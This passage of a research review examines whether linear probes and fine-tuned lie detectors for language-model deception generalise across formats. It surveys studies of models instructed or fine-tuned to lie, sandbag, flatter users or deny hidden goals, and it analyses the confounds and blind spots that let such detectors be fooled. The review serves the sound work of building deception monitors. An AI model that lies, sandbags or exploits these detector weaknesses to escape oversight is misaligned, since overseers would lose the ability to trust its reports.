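Al Zami and colleagues extended the method to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and added characters who deny knowing things they know, along with honest counterparts. The resulting direction had a mean AUROC of 0.916 across six data sets. Ordinary probes trained on one of those data sets averaged 0.983 on that data set and 0.732 on the other five, and six of the 30 transfer scores were below chance. In Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, however, the direction from the characters averaged only 0.453, compared with 0.559 for ordinary probes. The direction still failed after the researchers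 got Qwen to stay in character much more often, so breaks in character do not fully explain the failure.

### The case for several representations

Natarajan and colleagues argue that deception is "inherently heterogeneous" and that researchers should match a probe to the type they want to detect. They used the same instruction-pair design as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, but mainly on a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B. The probe trained with the default pair of instructions had an AUROC of 0.984 on a game where the model has to convince the user of something false, and 0.518 on sandbagging.

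In their comparison of about 2,000 probes, the pair of honest and dishonest instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, far more than any other factor. The layer explained 2.7%, the set of factual statements 2.5% and the choice of tokens 0.6%. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the instructions explained 71.0%.

The content of a statement could have little effect on the probes in this design, because the same statements follow both instructions and the probes do not read the last five tokens, where a statement usually becomes true or false. This weakens the researchers' inference that the probes detect deceptive intent rather than content. Any two pairs of instructions also differ in wording, so the 70.6% figure does not measure only the differences between kinds of deception.

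The case for separate representations rests more on what happened when they varied the type. They took 16 types of deception from a 1991 taxonomy, including evasion, bluffing, concealment and forgery, and wrote a pair of instructions for each. They then compared three ways of choosing a probe for ten test sets:

| Choice of probe | Mean AUROC | Gain over the default |
|---|---|---|
| Default instructions | 0.689 | |
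| Best single probe, chosen on separate validation data | 0.721 | 0.032 |
| Best of the 16 type-specific probes for each test set | 0.797 | 0.108 |

If one direction worked for all kinds of deception, a well-chosen single probe should do nearly as well as 16 specialised ones. But the comparison favours the specialised probes, because the researchers chose them after seeing their scores on the test data. The highest of 16 noisy scores will usually exceed the score of a probe chosen in advance, even if all the probes are equally good.

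To check whether the differences between probes were just noise, they split each test set in half, chose the best probe on one half and scored all the probes on the other. The chosen probe came first again in 45% of cases, compared with 6.25% by chance, so the differences are not just noise. But this does not show that the best probe is the one whose type matches the test set.

Another of their experiments comes closer to separating the type of deception from the prompt format. For each of the 16 types, they prompted the model to deceive in that way or to refrain, using different wording from the probes' training instructions. Every probe was therefore tested on new wording, but only one probe per test set had been trained on the same type of deception. That probe ranked among the top three in eight of the 16 test sets, compared with three expected by chance, and it beat the default probe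 in 12. Matching the type of deception therefore seems to help even when the wording differs. All of these prompts told the model how to behave, so the experiment compares only types of instructed deception.

The model may not represent each of the 16 types of deception separately. Across the ten original test sets, the scores of the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies correlated with one another at 0.84 to 0.97. Many of the probes, whatever their type, also did well on several of the new test sets. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the 16 pairs of instructions give access to a smaller number of directions for deceptive intent, and acknowledge that part of what each probe detects is shared.

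Luikham also found differences between types of deception. A classifier trained to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty recognised 92.5% of spontaneous fabrications when the training data contained spontaneous deception, but only 16.4% when it contained instructed deception. Poulis and colleagues conclude that truth directions depend on the layer, the type of task and the instructions, and that earlier work overstated how universal they are.

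### Liars' Bench

Kretschmar and colleagues built Liars' Bench (2025) to test detectors on a wide range of lies. It contains seven data sets with a total of 72,863 lies and honest responses, all written by four open-weight models. Two of the data sets come from models that the researchers fine-tuned to lie, for example by denying that they know the user's gender.

The benchmark's standard probe is trained on instruction pairs and uses activations from layer 20. Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe the same way at layer 40, the middle of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The table shows both probes' AUROC on the five data sets that do not involve fine-tuned models.

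| Lie | Does the prompt encourage it? | Layer 20 | Layer 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user of something false about the model, for example that it is human | Yes | 1.00 | 0.972 |
| False statement about the world | Yes | 0.95 | 0.971 |
| False report about insider trading | Yes | 0.93 | 0.338 |
| Wrong choice on a hazardous question | No | 0.41 | 0.675 |
| False denial of hazardous knowledge | No | 0.12 | 0.936 |

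At layer 20, the results suggest a division between lies that the prompt encourages, which the probe detects, and lies that the prompt does not encourage, which it misses. This division disappears at layer 40, where the probe does well on false denials but ranks honest insider-trading reports as more deceptive than dishonest ones. A researcher who looked at only one of these layers could draw the wrong conclusion about which kinds of deception belong together.

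The false denials also show how wording can reverse a ranking. Llama denied knowing the answer in 125 of the 139 lies and 135 of the 2,000 honest responses. Al Zami and colleagues point out that sorting the responses by whether they contain a denial gives an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations. A probe that responded only to denials would have an AUROC of 0.084 if it gave them low scores, close to the 0.12 at layer 20, and 0.916 if it gave them high scores, close to the 0.936 at layer 40.

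Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, also found reversed rankings on false denials in Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. They trained several types of probe on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and most had an AUROC between 0.12 and 0.19 on false denials. They infer that the model's representation of a direct fabrication is inverted relative to its representation of a false denial, but a reversed correlation with wording would also produce these scores. Wording may explain less in Mistral than in Llama, though, because many more of Mistral's honest responses were denials.

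To control for wording, Al Zami and colleagues selected 78 lies and 112 honest responses from Llama that all consisted of the sentence "I do not know the answer." The layer-40 probe separated the lies from the honest responses with an AUROC of 0.779, while 97.5% of randomly chosen directions scored below 0.733. Something other than the wording of the response therefore transferred from the instruction pairs to the false denials. It may not have been deception, because the lies and the honest denials were answers to different questions.

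The directions from deceptive characters did less well under this control, with AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.72, within the range of random directions. On the full data set, a direction built only from the new characters flagged 88% of all 139 lies and 95% of the honest denials, so it mainly detected the wording of a denial. The high average for these directions across data sets therefore partly reflects wording.

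Liars' Bench also reports that the layer-40 probe ranked the 139 lies about hazardous knowledge well above the honest responses, but caught none of them with a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary responses. In terms of the five claims about format-invariance, the direction transferred without the threshold. Detection rates alone would have made this look like a complete failure of transfer.

### Whether the model wrote the training examples

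The instruction pairs are off-policy, but the responses in Liars' Bench are on-policy. That difference alone could make a probe fail, even if all kinds of deception shared a direction.

Kirch and colleagues (2026) tested probes for eight model behaviours in *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation*. According to Al Zami and colleagues' summary, the probes performed worse when the training text did not come from the model itself. Changing the domain of the data also lowered AUROC, most of all for deception. Both effects can contribute to a poor transfer score when a probe trained on supplied statements is tested on a model's own lies in a new scenario.

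Al Zami and colleagues compared the two sources of text in Llama. A probe trained on instruction pairs had a mean AUROC of 0.778 on the five data sets in the table. Training on 3,285 of Llama's own responses, about half of them lies, raised the mean to 0.878. Authorship may not account for the whole gain, because Llama's own responses also came from different prompts and contained different lies. On the identically worded denials, the probe trained on Llama's own responses did worse than the probe trained on instruction pairs. Its AUROC of 0.686 was within the range of random directions.

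Training a lie detector on a model's own lies does not guarantee that it will detect other kinds of deception. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 labelled examples for *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a study published by Anthropic. Most were responses from open-weight models in 12 settings, including sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion), sandbagging, false statements under pressure and false explanations of the model's own reasoning.

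They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to read a transcript and answer whether it contained a lie. Unlike training a linear probe, which fits one direction to fixed activations, fine-tuning could change the computation throughout the network. They trained on half the types of lie and tested on the other half. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the trained types, but on new types it levelled off at about 0.70 to 0.75, barely above what the original model achieved when asked the same question.

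Detectors transferred better between settings that resembled each other. A detector trained on a model's false claims that it could not handle text-based pictures also worked well when the model deliberately played chess badly, another setting where it claims to be less able than it is. Detectors trained on factual lies did not transfer to role-play. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that the detectors learned surface features of each setting. Training on more types of deception together did not help with new types.

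This supports the view that a classifier can learn to detect several kinds of lie without learning a general concept of lying. The evidence about how the original models represent deception is indirect, because fine-tuning may have taught the classifier to use surface features that were enough to classify the training examples, even if the activations also contained a more general signal.

Uncertain labels may also have lowered the transfer scores. When the researchers had GPT-5 review the labels with full information about each example, it changed about a quarter of them. They also note that playing a company spokesperson may change a model's beliefs, in which case a perfect lie detector should not flag its false statements. But a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 when asked whether a response was a lie, so the labels cannot have been arbitrary.

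### A spectrum of directions

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying and colleagues argue that a model can have both general and domain-specific representations of truth. On their account, some directions in the model's activations distinguish truth from falsehood in every domain, some in only one, and others in several but not all. A probe trained on one domain combines general and specific directions. It may fail in other domains because the specific ones dominate, even though a general one exists.

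Their statements cover five domains: truths by definition, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction and ethical judgements. Probes trained on any one domain transferred well to the others. In four of the five, the user always asks for a fact and the assistant replies with the true or false statement. Transfer between those four therefore tests generalisation across subjects within a single format.

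They also built two sets of lies. In the sycophantic set, the user claims expertise and endorses an answer to a multiple-choice question. The model lies when it changes its earlier answer to agree with the user. In the honest cases, the user endorses the model's earlier answer. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a detector of agreement could not tell them apart. In the other set, the user tells the model to pretend to be dishonest and so expects false statements. The researchers label a true statement as a lie because it violates that expectation.

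Probes trained on the five domains scored only about 0.55 on these sets. Format may contribute to the failure on sycophancy, because a letter chosen after a long personal introduction looks very different from a one-sentence fact. The labels are also a problem in the other set. A probe trained on it had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary statements, but a probe that tracked factual truth would also be expected to reverse its ranking when the labels reverse, so this result is not good evidence for a separate representation of dishonesty.

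Across all pairs of training and test sets, the covariance-adjusted cosine between the two probes predicted AUROC with an $R^2$ of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the plain cosine. Al Zami and colleagues also found that the adjusted cosine was the better predictor, but by a smaller margin ($R^2$ of 0.67 against 0.41), using directions from different groups of role-play questions.

The adjusted cosine and AUROC are mathematically linked, so a close fit is partly to be expected. The fit does not show whether the misalignment comes from the kind of deception, the format or the features that training happened to select.

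To look for the directions themselves, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all the domains together, removed its direction from the activations and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this several times, then did the same for groups of domains and finally for single domains. The first general direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on insider trading. The single-domain directions were highly accurate in their own domain and close to chance in the others.

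The specific directions are convincing evidence that some information about truth is not shared. The general directions are less conclusive evidence that some is shared, because the researchers found them by training on every domain, and a probe trained that way can combine separate directions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a similar pattern for whether a model's answers are correct. Probes trained on one data set had AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on three others. Joint training improved the scores for Qwen2-7B by 31 and 28 percentage points on two of them, but made little difference for the small GPT-2 models.

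As with formats, training a probe on several kinds of deception and testing it on another is a better way to look for a shared component. Al Zami and colleagues did this in Llama, training probes on five of six data sets and testing them on the sixth. The mean AUROC was 0.850, compared with 0.732 for probes trained on a single data set. It was 0.915 when they left out the false denials of hazardous knowledge. This is good evidence that most of these data sets share a component, although it may still be something that accompanies deception rather than deception itself.

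Pooling did not always help. When Moustafa and colleagues combined fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, the mixture was not the best training set for any of their four tests. But all three came from one collection of synthetic conversations, so mixing them varied the kind of deception much more than the setting. The data sets that Al Zami and colleagues pooled differed in both, which may be why their probes transferred better.

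Comparing models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant, gives the clearest sign that the kind of deception matters apart from format. Ying and colleagues trained probes on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements and applied them to sycophantic lies. For two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, the AUROC was 0.74 in both base versions but 0.59 and 0.62 in the chat versions. The sycophancy probes were also less aligned with the probes for the other domains in the chat models.

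The statements and the sycophantic lies differ in format for both the base and post-trained models, so that difference alone cannot explain why transfer is worse after post-training. Ying and colleagues conclude that post-training moves the representation of sycophantic lying away from those of other kinds of falsehood, and suggest that this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. In the Qwen models, the effect appeared only when the researchers used a stronger penalty on large probe weights. Even in the base models, the AUROC was below 0.75, and the difference in format could account for some of this considerable shortfall.

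## What successful transfer supports

Suppose a probe trained on one format of deception scores well on another. The argument from that score to an abstract representation of deception has four parts:

1. The score is better than chance would produce.
2. Nothing except deception distinguishes the two classes in the same way in both formats.
3. The probe's direction therefore tracks deception.
4. The model therefore has an abstract representation of deception.

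### Chance when there are only two formats

The usual way to test a transfer score is to shuffle the labels in format B repeatedly and count how often the shuffled AUROC is at least as high as the real one. With 1,000 deceptive and 1,000 honest responses, the shuffled scores have a standard deviation of 0.013, so even an AUROC of 0.55 is well above chance.

But this test shows only that the probe's scores are related to the labels in format B, which can be true even if the two formats don't share a coding direction. If the coding directions are unrelated, format A's probe is a random direction in format B. A random direction is rarely exactly perpendicular to the coding direction, and when the classes are far apart, a slight alignment with it is enough to separate them and move the probe's score far from 0.5.

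Suppose the activations in format B vary along 50 dimensions with equal noise in each, and the two class means are 10 noise units apart. Fifty dimensions is realistic, since Ying and colleagues found that their Llama activations varied along far fewer dimensions than their 8,192 entries suggest. The typical cosine between a random direction and the coding direction is $1/\sqrt{50} \approx 0.14$. Along the probe, the class means are therefore $10 \times 0.14 = 1.4$ noise units apart, and

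$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{1.4}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = \Phi(1) \approx 0.84 .$$

If the random direction happens to point the other way, the AUROC is 0.16.

With these numbers, every AUROC between 0 and 1 is about equally likely. Unrelated coding directions would give a score above 0.84 about 16% of the time and above 0.95 about 5% of the time. Scores above 0.95 would be more common if the classes were better separated, rising to about 21% with means 20 noise units apart.

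With more examples, we can estimate more precisely how much these two coding directions overlap, but we can't tell whether they overlap by luck. With 1,000 examples per class, the 95% interval around an AUROC of 0.84 is already narrow, at about 0.82 to 0.86. Only another format can provide a second draw, so the unit of replication is the format. This applies the geometric null of Bernardi and colleagues, which keeps the conditions distinct but randomises their positions, to an experiment with very few conditions.

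The next table shows how quickly the chance of a probe transferring by luck falls as more formats are tested. It assumes the same 50 dimensions and 10 noise units, and a single probe tested on several formats whose coding directions are unrelated to the probe's direction and to one another.

| New formats tested | Mean AUROC that luck alone exceeds 5% of the time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.84 |
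| 4 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.65 |

Two quiz sheets that differ only in punctuation provide little more evidence than one format. Testing a pair of formats in both directions also adds little, because the two scores depend on the same cosine if the noise is the same in both formats. The 12 single-format scores from a grid of four formats come from only six pairs.

Nyoma ran 18 tests of transfer between role-play and bluffing, with a mean AUROC of 0.873, but all 18 compare the same two kinds of prompt. The relative codes in those tests have 48 entries, so they vary along at most 48 dimensions. If lies and honest answers were 10 standard deviations of the noise apart, two unrelated coding directions would reach 0.873 by chance about one time in eight. Repeating the test in three models helps only if chance alignment can differ between them, and relative representations are meant to make the models'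 codes alike.

Jayabahu's results across five wordings of an honest or deceptive instruction are much better evidence. At layer 20, all 20 ordered pairs of wordings scored at least 0.962. If the directions were unrelated, each of the ten unordered pairs would have only about a 4% chance of scoring this high, so luck is very unlikely to explain the results.

Choosing a probe's sign after seeing its results makes it more likely to score well by chance. Von Klinski and colleagues tested two probes, each built from the answers "yes" and "no" to a single question, either "Are you a helpful AI?" or "Are you being deceptive?" In one test, where the model played a character with a false belief, the helpfulness probe separated true from false answers with an AUROC of 1.000, and the deceptiveness probe scored 0.000. The developers of the deceptiveness probe had already reversed its sign because of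 earlier results. If researchers can reverse a probe whenever it scores below 0.5, unrelated directions will score above 0.95 in 10% of cases instead of 5%.

### Lying and selfishness in the brain

Deception usually accompanies other behaviour, such as selfishness when someone lies for money. If every lie in the data is selfish and every truthful message is generous, a classifier can succeed by detecting selfishness instead of deception. Lee, Niu and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Distinguishing deception from its confounds*, using brain scans of 33 people playing two games.

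In both games, the participant sees two ways of dividing money with another player, such as $10 for the participant and $7 for the other player, or the reverse. The other player chooses between them but can't see the amounts, so the participant sends a message to influence the choice. The games differ only in this message. In the deception game, it states that one option will earn the other player more money, which is either true or false. In the control game, it states only which option the participant would prefer the other player to choose, and Lee and colleagues treat it as neither true nor false.

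The researchers trained a classifier on the deception game. Given two averaged brain images from a new participant, one from lies and one from truthful messages, it identified which was which 78.8% of the time. When they applied it to the control game, where nobody could lie, it distinguished selfish from generous messages 69.7% of the time, which was not significantly worse. It also failed to distinguish lies from messages that were selfish but not deceptive.

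In this experiment, successful transfer counts against the classifier. A study of deception should therefore check that the probe transfers to new formats that contain deception, and that it does not transfer to matched formats that contain the suspected cue without deception.

Lee and colleagues also found a way to correct the classifier. Let $b$ be its weights, and let $c$ be the covariance between brain activity and selfish choices in the control game. They removed the part of $b$ that lies along $c$:

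$$b' = b - \frac{c \cdot b}{c \cdot c}\,c .$$

Suppose a lie shifts brain activity by (1, 1), where the first entry comes from deception and the second from selfishness. Suppose also that a selfish message in the control game shifts it by (0, 1). A classifier with weights (1, 1) responds to both. Removing the part of its weights along (0, 1) leaves (1, 0), which responds only to deception.

The correction reduced accuracy only slightly. On single trials, where all the scores were low, the AUROC for lies fell from 0.566 to 0.560, while the correlation with selfish choices in the control game fell from 0.084 to nearly 0. The corrected classifier could also distinguish lies from selfish honest messages, though only with an AUROC of 0.533. Much of a classifier's transfer can therefore come from a shared cue even when the classifier also contains some signal specific to deception. But the correction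 removes only the cues that the control game contains, so for language models we have to work out what those cues might be.

### An instruction to lie

The prompts "Write an incorrect answer in the box" and "could you send me a wrong answer to this one?" share few words, but both ask for a falsehood. A probe that detects this request will transfer between them even if the model does not represent its own answer as deceptive.

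As a control, Jayabahu gave the model honest and deceptive instructions and then inserted responses that stated no value for the secret bit. None of these responses could be a lie, yet probes trained on their activations still separated the two instructions. A high score on instructed deception therefore does not by itself show that a probe detects lying.

The opposite control keeps the deception and removes the instruction to deceive. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, detectors separated deceptive from truthful responses with AUROCs of 0.90 to 1.00 when the deception was prompted and 0.53 to 0.72 when it was not. We would expect this gap if the detectors relied largely on the instruction, but some of the labels were doubtful. One response labelled as spontaneously deceptive disclosed a security breach in nearly the same words as its truthful counterpart,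 so no detector should be expected to separate the two.

A third control puts a truthful and a false answer after the same prompt. When von Klinski and colleagues did this with their misguided characters, such as conspiracy theorists, several probes that had looked accurate in Llama 3.3 70B did much worse. AUROC fell from 0.862 to 0.438 for the standard instruction-trained probe, and from 0.901 to 0.328 for a probe based on asking the model whether it has just lied.

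Obedience may explain part of the collapse. Chat models learn to be honest, so an honest answer is usually also an obedient one. To separate the two, von Klinski and colleagues gave the model questions such as "What is 7+6?" and told it to put the answer in square brackets. They supplied a true answer that broke this rule, "(13)", and a false answer that followed it, "[11]". All but one of the existing probes had an AUROC below 0.4, so they tended to rate the obedient false answers as more honest than the disobedient true ones.

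The researchers then trained a new probe on data that included instructions to answer falsely, each paired with both the true and the false answer. It scored 1.000 on the bracket test and 0.976 on the characters with a shared prompt. Removing the correlation between obedience and truth from the training data was evidently enough to change which feature the probe used.

### Fiction, mistakes and uncertainty

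Both of Nyoma's deceptive prompts propose a game, so a probe that detects make-believe rather than deception could transfer between them. This worry is realistic because Natarajan and colleagues found that the default instruction-trained probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction.

They also trained seven control probes on non-deceptive behaviours, such as role-play, joking and ignorance. These probes' scores correlated with one another and formed a separate cluster from the deception probes' scores. This suggests that the deception probes do not simply detect role-play, although separate clusters can still overlap. A more direct control would use the same game for both classes, with a character who lies in one version and tells the truth in the other, and do the same with plain questions.

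A probe could also detect that a statement is false, without detecting anything about why the model made it. If every lie is false and every honest answer is true in both formats, a probe for falsity will transfer perfectly. The travel agent with unsold tours of Sydney shows which examples would separate falsity from deception:

| | True statement | False statement |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | "Canberra", in answer to a plain question | "Sydney", from a model that never learned the right answer |
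| Deceptive | "Sydney is the city most visitors come to see", to avoid naming the capital | "Sydney", to sell a tour |

Most experiments compare only honest true statements with deceptive false ones. A probe for deception should also separate honest from deceptive statements when both are true or both are false, whereas a probe for falsity would separate true statements from false ones.

Uncertainty is harder to remove. A question about a capital has one right answer and many wrong ones, so a model instructed to lie may be less sure what to write next. Nyoma's list of open problems includes distinguishing a model that knows the answer and lies from one that is unsure. To control for uncertainty, an experimenter could add honest answers to hard questions and lies that the model tells with high confidence, then compare honest and deceptive answers to which the model assigns similar probabilities.

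In a related test, Von Klinski and colleagues filled the prompt with examples in which wrong answers earned points, until the model was more likely to give a false answer than a true one. The standard instruction-trained probe scored 0.399 in Llama, so it may partly track how likely an answer is. Two probes trained on plain true and false statements scored 0.982 and 1.000. Likelihood is therefore a plausible explanation for some probes' results but a poor one for others', so researchers have to test each probe separately.

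### The words of the answer

If a word appears more often in lies than in honest answers in every format, a probe can transfer by detecting that word. An experimenter can check for this by training a classifier that sees only the text on format A and testing it on format B, as with the probe. If the classifier scores as well as the probe, the transfer result is no evidence that the activations contain anything beyond the wording.

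*Caught in the Act* (2025) includes a different sort of text-only comparison. It prompts GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to rate arguments for deception and compares these models with probes. This is a sensible way to compare detectors, but a large model's ratings depend on what it has already learned about deceptive arguments. We can't use those ratings to identify which words in the probe's training data revealed the label.

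The probe may also detect a word the model has not yet written. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, asked models to judge statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" by answering "True" or "False". The instructions told the model to be truthful, to be deceptive, or neither. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct judged 97% of simple affirmative statements correctly under the truthful instruction and 10% under the deceptive one. Under all three instructions, probes could predict just before the answer which word the model was supposed to give. They were most accurate around layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct.

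A probe can transfer across prompt formats without detecting deception if the experimenter uses only true statements. Every honest answer is then "True" and every lie is "False" in every format, so a probe that predicts the model's next word will look like a perfect deception probe. Using equal numbers of true and false statements solves this problem, because half the lies will then be "True".

Long and colleagues conclude that a single boundary predicts the answer under all three instructions and that the model preserves its factual knowledge when it lies. Their experiment does not quite show this, because they trained separate probes for each instruction. Within either condition, a probe for the answer and a probe for the facts would perform equally well, as in Jayabahu's secret-bit game. Training under one instruction and testing under the other would distinguish the two.

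Balancing true and false statements also helps show whether a probe relies on more than the statement's truth and the model's answer. Suppose a model represents only whether the statement is true and whether its coming answer is "True", each on its own axis. The four combinations form a square, with honest answers on one diagonal and lies on the other, so a linear probe cannot separate them. If a linear probe does succeed on balanced data, the activations must contain something more, such as a signal for the mismatch between answer and fact. The extra signal could still be the instruction to lie, so balancing does not replace the controls for instructions.

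The strongest control for wording is to keep the text the same whether or not the model is lying. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained two models to have different hidden goals and had both deny having one of those goals, so one model lied and the other told the truth. With the written reasoning removed, a probe separated the two models' activations with an AUROC of 0.995. No text-only classifier could do this, since the transcripts had the same structure and contained the same denial.

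### Where the examples come from

A probe can also succeed by detecting which collection an example came from. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, a probe distinguished types of reasoning perfectly, but it could instead have been identifying the source of the questions, because each type came from its own collection. Limiting the comparison to the two collections with four answer options barely reduced accuracy, so the number of options was not the only cue.

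The researchers conclude that format explains the entire separation, because the probe's accuracy fell to chance once they corrected for the source. But the correction would also have removed any real difference between the types of reasoning.

The study therefore shows that format and reasoning cannot be distinguished using these data, which is a weaker conclusion than the researchers draw. No statistical correction can separate two things that always occur together. The experimenter has to collect the missing combinations, which in a deception study means collecting both honest and deceptive responses for every template and every data source.

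Every model should supply both honest and deceptive responses. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) made two versions of each of five language models, one fine-tuned on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong ones. Zolfaghari calls the result "synthetic dishonesty" but does not claim that the version trained on wrong answers knows the right ones. Zolfaghari then tested whether probes could distinguish the two versions' activations.

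Transfer was nearly perfect in four of the five models, where probes trained on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, scored between 0.993 and 1.000 on exam questions from MMLU. In the smallest model, Pythia-1.4B, the probe scored 0.913. On its face, this result would support the claim that the models represent dishonesty abstractly.

All the honest activations came from one version of the model and all the dishonest ones from the other. To see how much this mattered, Zolfaghari fine-tuned two more versions on random subsets of data unrelated to whether answers were honest. A probe could tell these versions apart with an AUROC of about 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer on. Fine-tuning evidently leaves differences in the activations that identify the version, and a probe that detects such differences could transfer to new questions just as well as one that detects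 dishonesty.

Zolfaghari argues that the fingerprint is largely separate from the signal for dishonesty, because the cosine between the two directions was mostly below 0.05. This is weak evidence, since each training run may leave its own fingerprint. The difference between the two control versions therefore need not resemble the accidental difference between the honest and dishonest versions, and two unrelated fingerprints would probably also have a low cosine.

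The direction also did badly on paraphrases of the original type of question, with AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.59. Zolfaghari concludes that it is tied to the phrasing of the questions, but that doesn't explain why it worked so well on MMLU, where all the questions were different. A better design would train several pairs of versions from different random starting points and test the probe on a pair it wasn't trained on. An accidental difference between the versions in one pair should not carry over to a new pair, but a general effect of learning wrong answers might.

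### When the cue is part of deception

Even if an experiment has enough formats to exclude luck and controls for all these cues, whether the probe's direction tracks deception depends partly on how we define deception. Some of the properties that rival explanations say the probe detects are themselves part of deception.

A probe that responds whenever a statement contradicts what the model believes detects exactly what Cooney and colleagues define as lying. It is not a deception detector under Smith and colleagues' definition, because it would also respond to an actor's lines in a play, which mislead nobody. It would also miss deception that uses true statements, such as a travel agent who avoids naming Australia's capital by saying something true about Sydney. Successful transfer can therefore show that a model represents lying without showing that it represents deception.

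Experimenters should decide whether they are looking for lying or deception before choosing controls. Honest mistakes belong among the controls in either case, but misleading truths are necessary as positive examples only if the target is deception. Experimenters cannot remove everything that goes with deception, because without the false belief, the intention to cause it and the means of causing it, there would be nothing left to detect.

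A list of controls cannot guarantee that no cue remains. In Gemma 4 31B, the probe based on asking the model whether it has lied was nearly perfect on all three of von Klinski and colleagues' tests, which covered likelihood, obedience and the beliefs of a character. Yet it scored 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same character prompt. The researchers don't know what else was driving its scores.

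Jayabahu's check on trials in which the model disobeyed suggests that the direction shared by the wordings tracks the instruction to deceive rather than the lie. Chance cannot explain the transfer here, but the transfer does not show that the direction tracks deception. The experimenter therefore needs to test the direction directly against whether the model lied, as well as control for the known cues.

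### Many dissimilar formats

If a direction tracks deception across formats and its threshold carries over too, the model has an abstract representation of deception in Bernardi and colleagues' sense. This conclusion covers only the formats, layer and token position in the experiment. The model may also have other directions that encode deception in only one format, like the domain-specific truth directions that Ying and colleagues found. Testing whether the model uses the shared direction when it writes a response requires an intervention.

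Researchers who call a representation of deception general usually mean that it would also hold in untested formats. The best argument for this is that a shared cue becomes a less likely explanation for transfer as the number of formats grows. To explain transfer across ten dissimilar formats, a cue would have to correlate with the label in all ten, and in the same direction each time.

As a rough estimate, suppose a cue that goes with deception in the training format has an even chance of doing so in each new format. The chance that it does so in all of ten new formats is $0.5^{10}$, or about one in a thousand. Ten formats may be too few, because activations reflect many features of a prompt. If 1,000 of these features could serve as cues, we should expect about one to go with deception in all ten formats. With 20 new formats, the expected number falls to about 0.001.

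This calculation assumes that the cue varies independently from one format to the next, which is often false. Testing more formats reduces the risk from accidental cues, such as length or a recurring word, but not from cues that come from the way the experimenter produces deception. For example, if the experimenter obtains every lie by asking for one, the instruction to lie accompanies the label in every format.

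The data set of Hollinsworth and colleagues shows what a better collection looks like. It has 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, with equal numbers of honest and deceptive examples and controls for length and number of messages. The lies come from several sources besides instructions. In many families, the assistant first answers a question truthfully or falsely and then has to say whether its answer was accurate:

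| First answer | Reply to "Did you answer accurately?" | Is the reply a lie? |
|---|---|---|
| True | Yes | No |
| True | No | Yes |
| False | Yes | Yes |
| False | No | No |

Predicting the label requires knowing both the reply and whether the first answer was true. In a two-by-two table of these variables, the lies fall in diagonally opposite cells, as with true and false statements.

Nineteen of the 28 families use follow-up questions of this general kind, so the families are more similar than their number suggests. Nearly all of the lies also contradict something earlier in the transcript or a well-known fact, and a probe could have learned to detect such contradictions. The hidden goals are a good test because they remove this cue. Nothing in the transcript contradicts the model's denial, and whether the denial is a lie depends on how the researchers trained the model.

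The probe could still have told the two models apart by their training, as in Zolfaghari's experiment. But Hollinsworth and colleagues had not trained it to distinguish these models, so it could only have picked up differences left by their training by accident. They also compared transcripts about a model's true hidden goal with transcripts about other goals, and the probes reached an AUROC of up to 0.997. Together, the two comparisons make it unlikely that wording or model identity explains the results.

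Here the argument from many formats rules out text-only cues, but it does not establish an abstract representation in the linear sense. The probe that separated the identical denials is a small transformer that combines activations from several layers and tokens. If a model represented its goal in one place and the content of its denial in another, this probe could compare the two and compute the conflict itself. The activations would have to contain both pieces of information, but not a direction for deception. A linear probe cannot make that comparison, so its success on balanced data would be stronger evidence about what the model represents.

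The variety of formats matters more than their number. For each cue that could explain the transfer, the probe should still score well on at least one format that lacks the cue or reverses its relation to the label. If a linear probe did this for instructions, obedience, fiction, uncertainty and wording, across enough formats to rule out luck, the best explanation would be that the model represents deception abstractly. In Jayabahu's experiment, a linear probe transferred consistently, but every wording contained an instruction. The experiment on hidden goals removed the instruction to lie and the differences in wording, but its probe was not linear.

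## What failed transfer supports

At one point in the trial, a classifier could decode context well from the monkeys' dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, even though CCGP for context was at chance. Bernardi and colleagues could conclude that the area did not represent context abstractly at that point, because they define abstraction by CCGP. Researchers who test deception probes often want to conclude more. When a probe trained on one set of prompts fails on another, they may infer that the model has no representation of deception common to both sets.

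A failed transfer test shows only that the direction found in training, at one layer and one token position, does not generalise. Before concluding that the model has no shared direction at any layer or position, the experimenter has to rule out the several reasons a probe can miss one that exists.

### Thirty transfer tests on small models

A 2026 replication seems to be strong evidence for separate representations. It used the role-play, insider-trading and sandbagging data sets that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had released with their study of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The 70B model had written the responses, and the replication ran them through five Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. For each model, it trained a probe on each data set and tested it on the other two. Mean AUROC on new examples from the training data set was between 0.88 and 0.91, depending on the model.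 Over the 30 tests on a different data set, the mean was 0.468.

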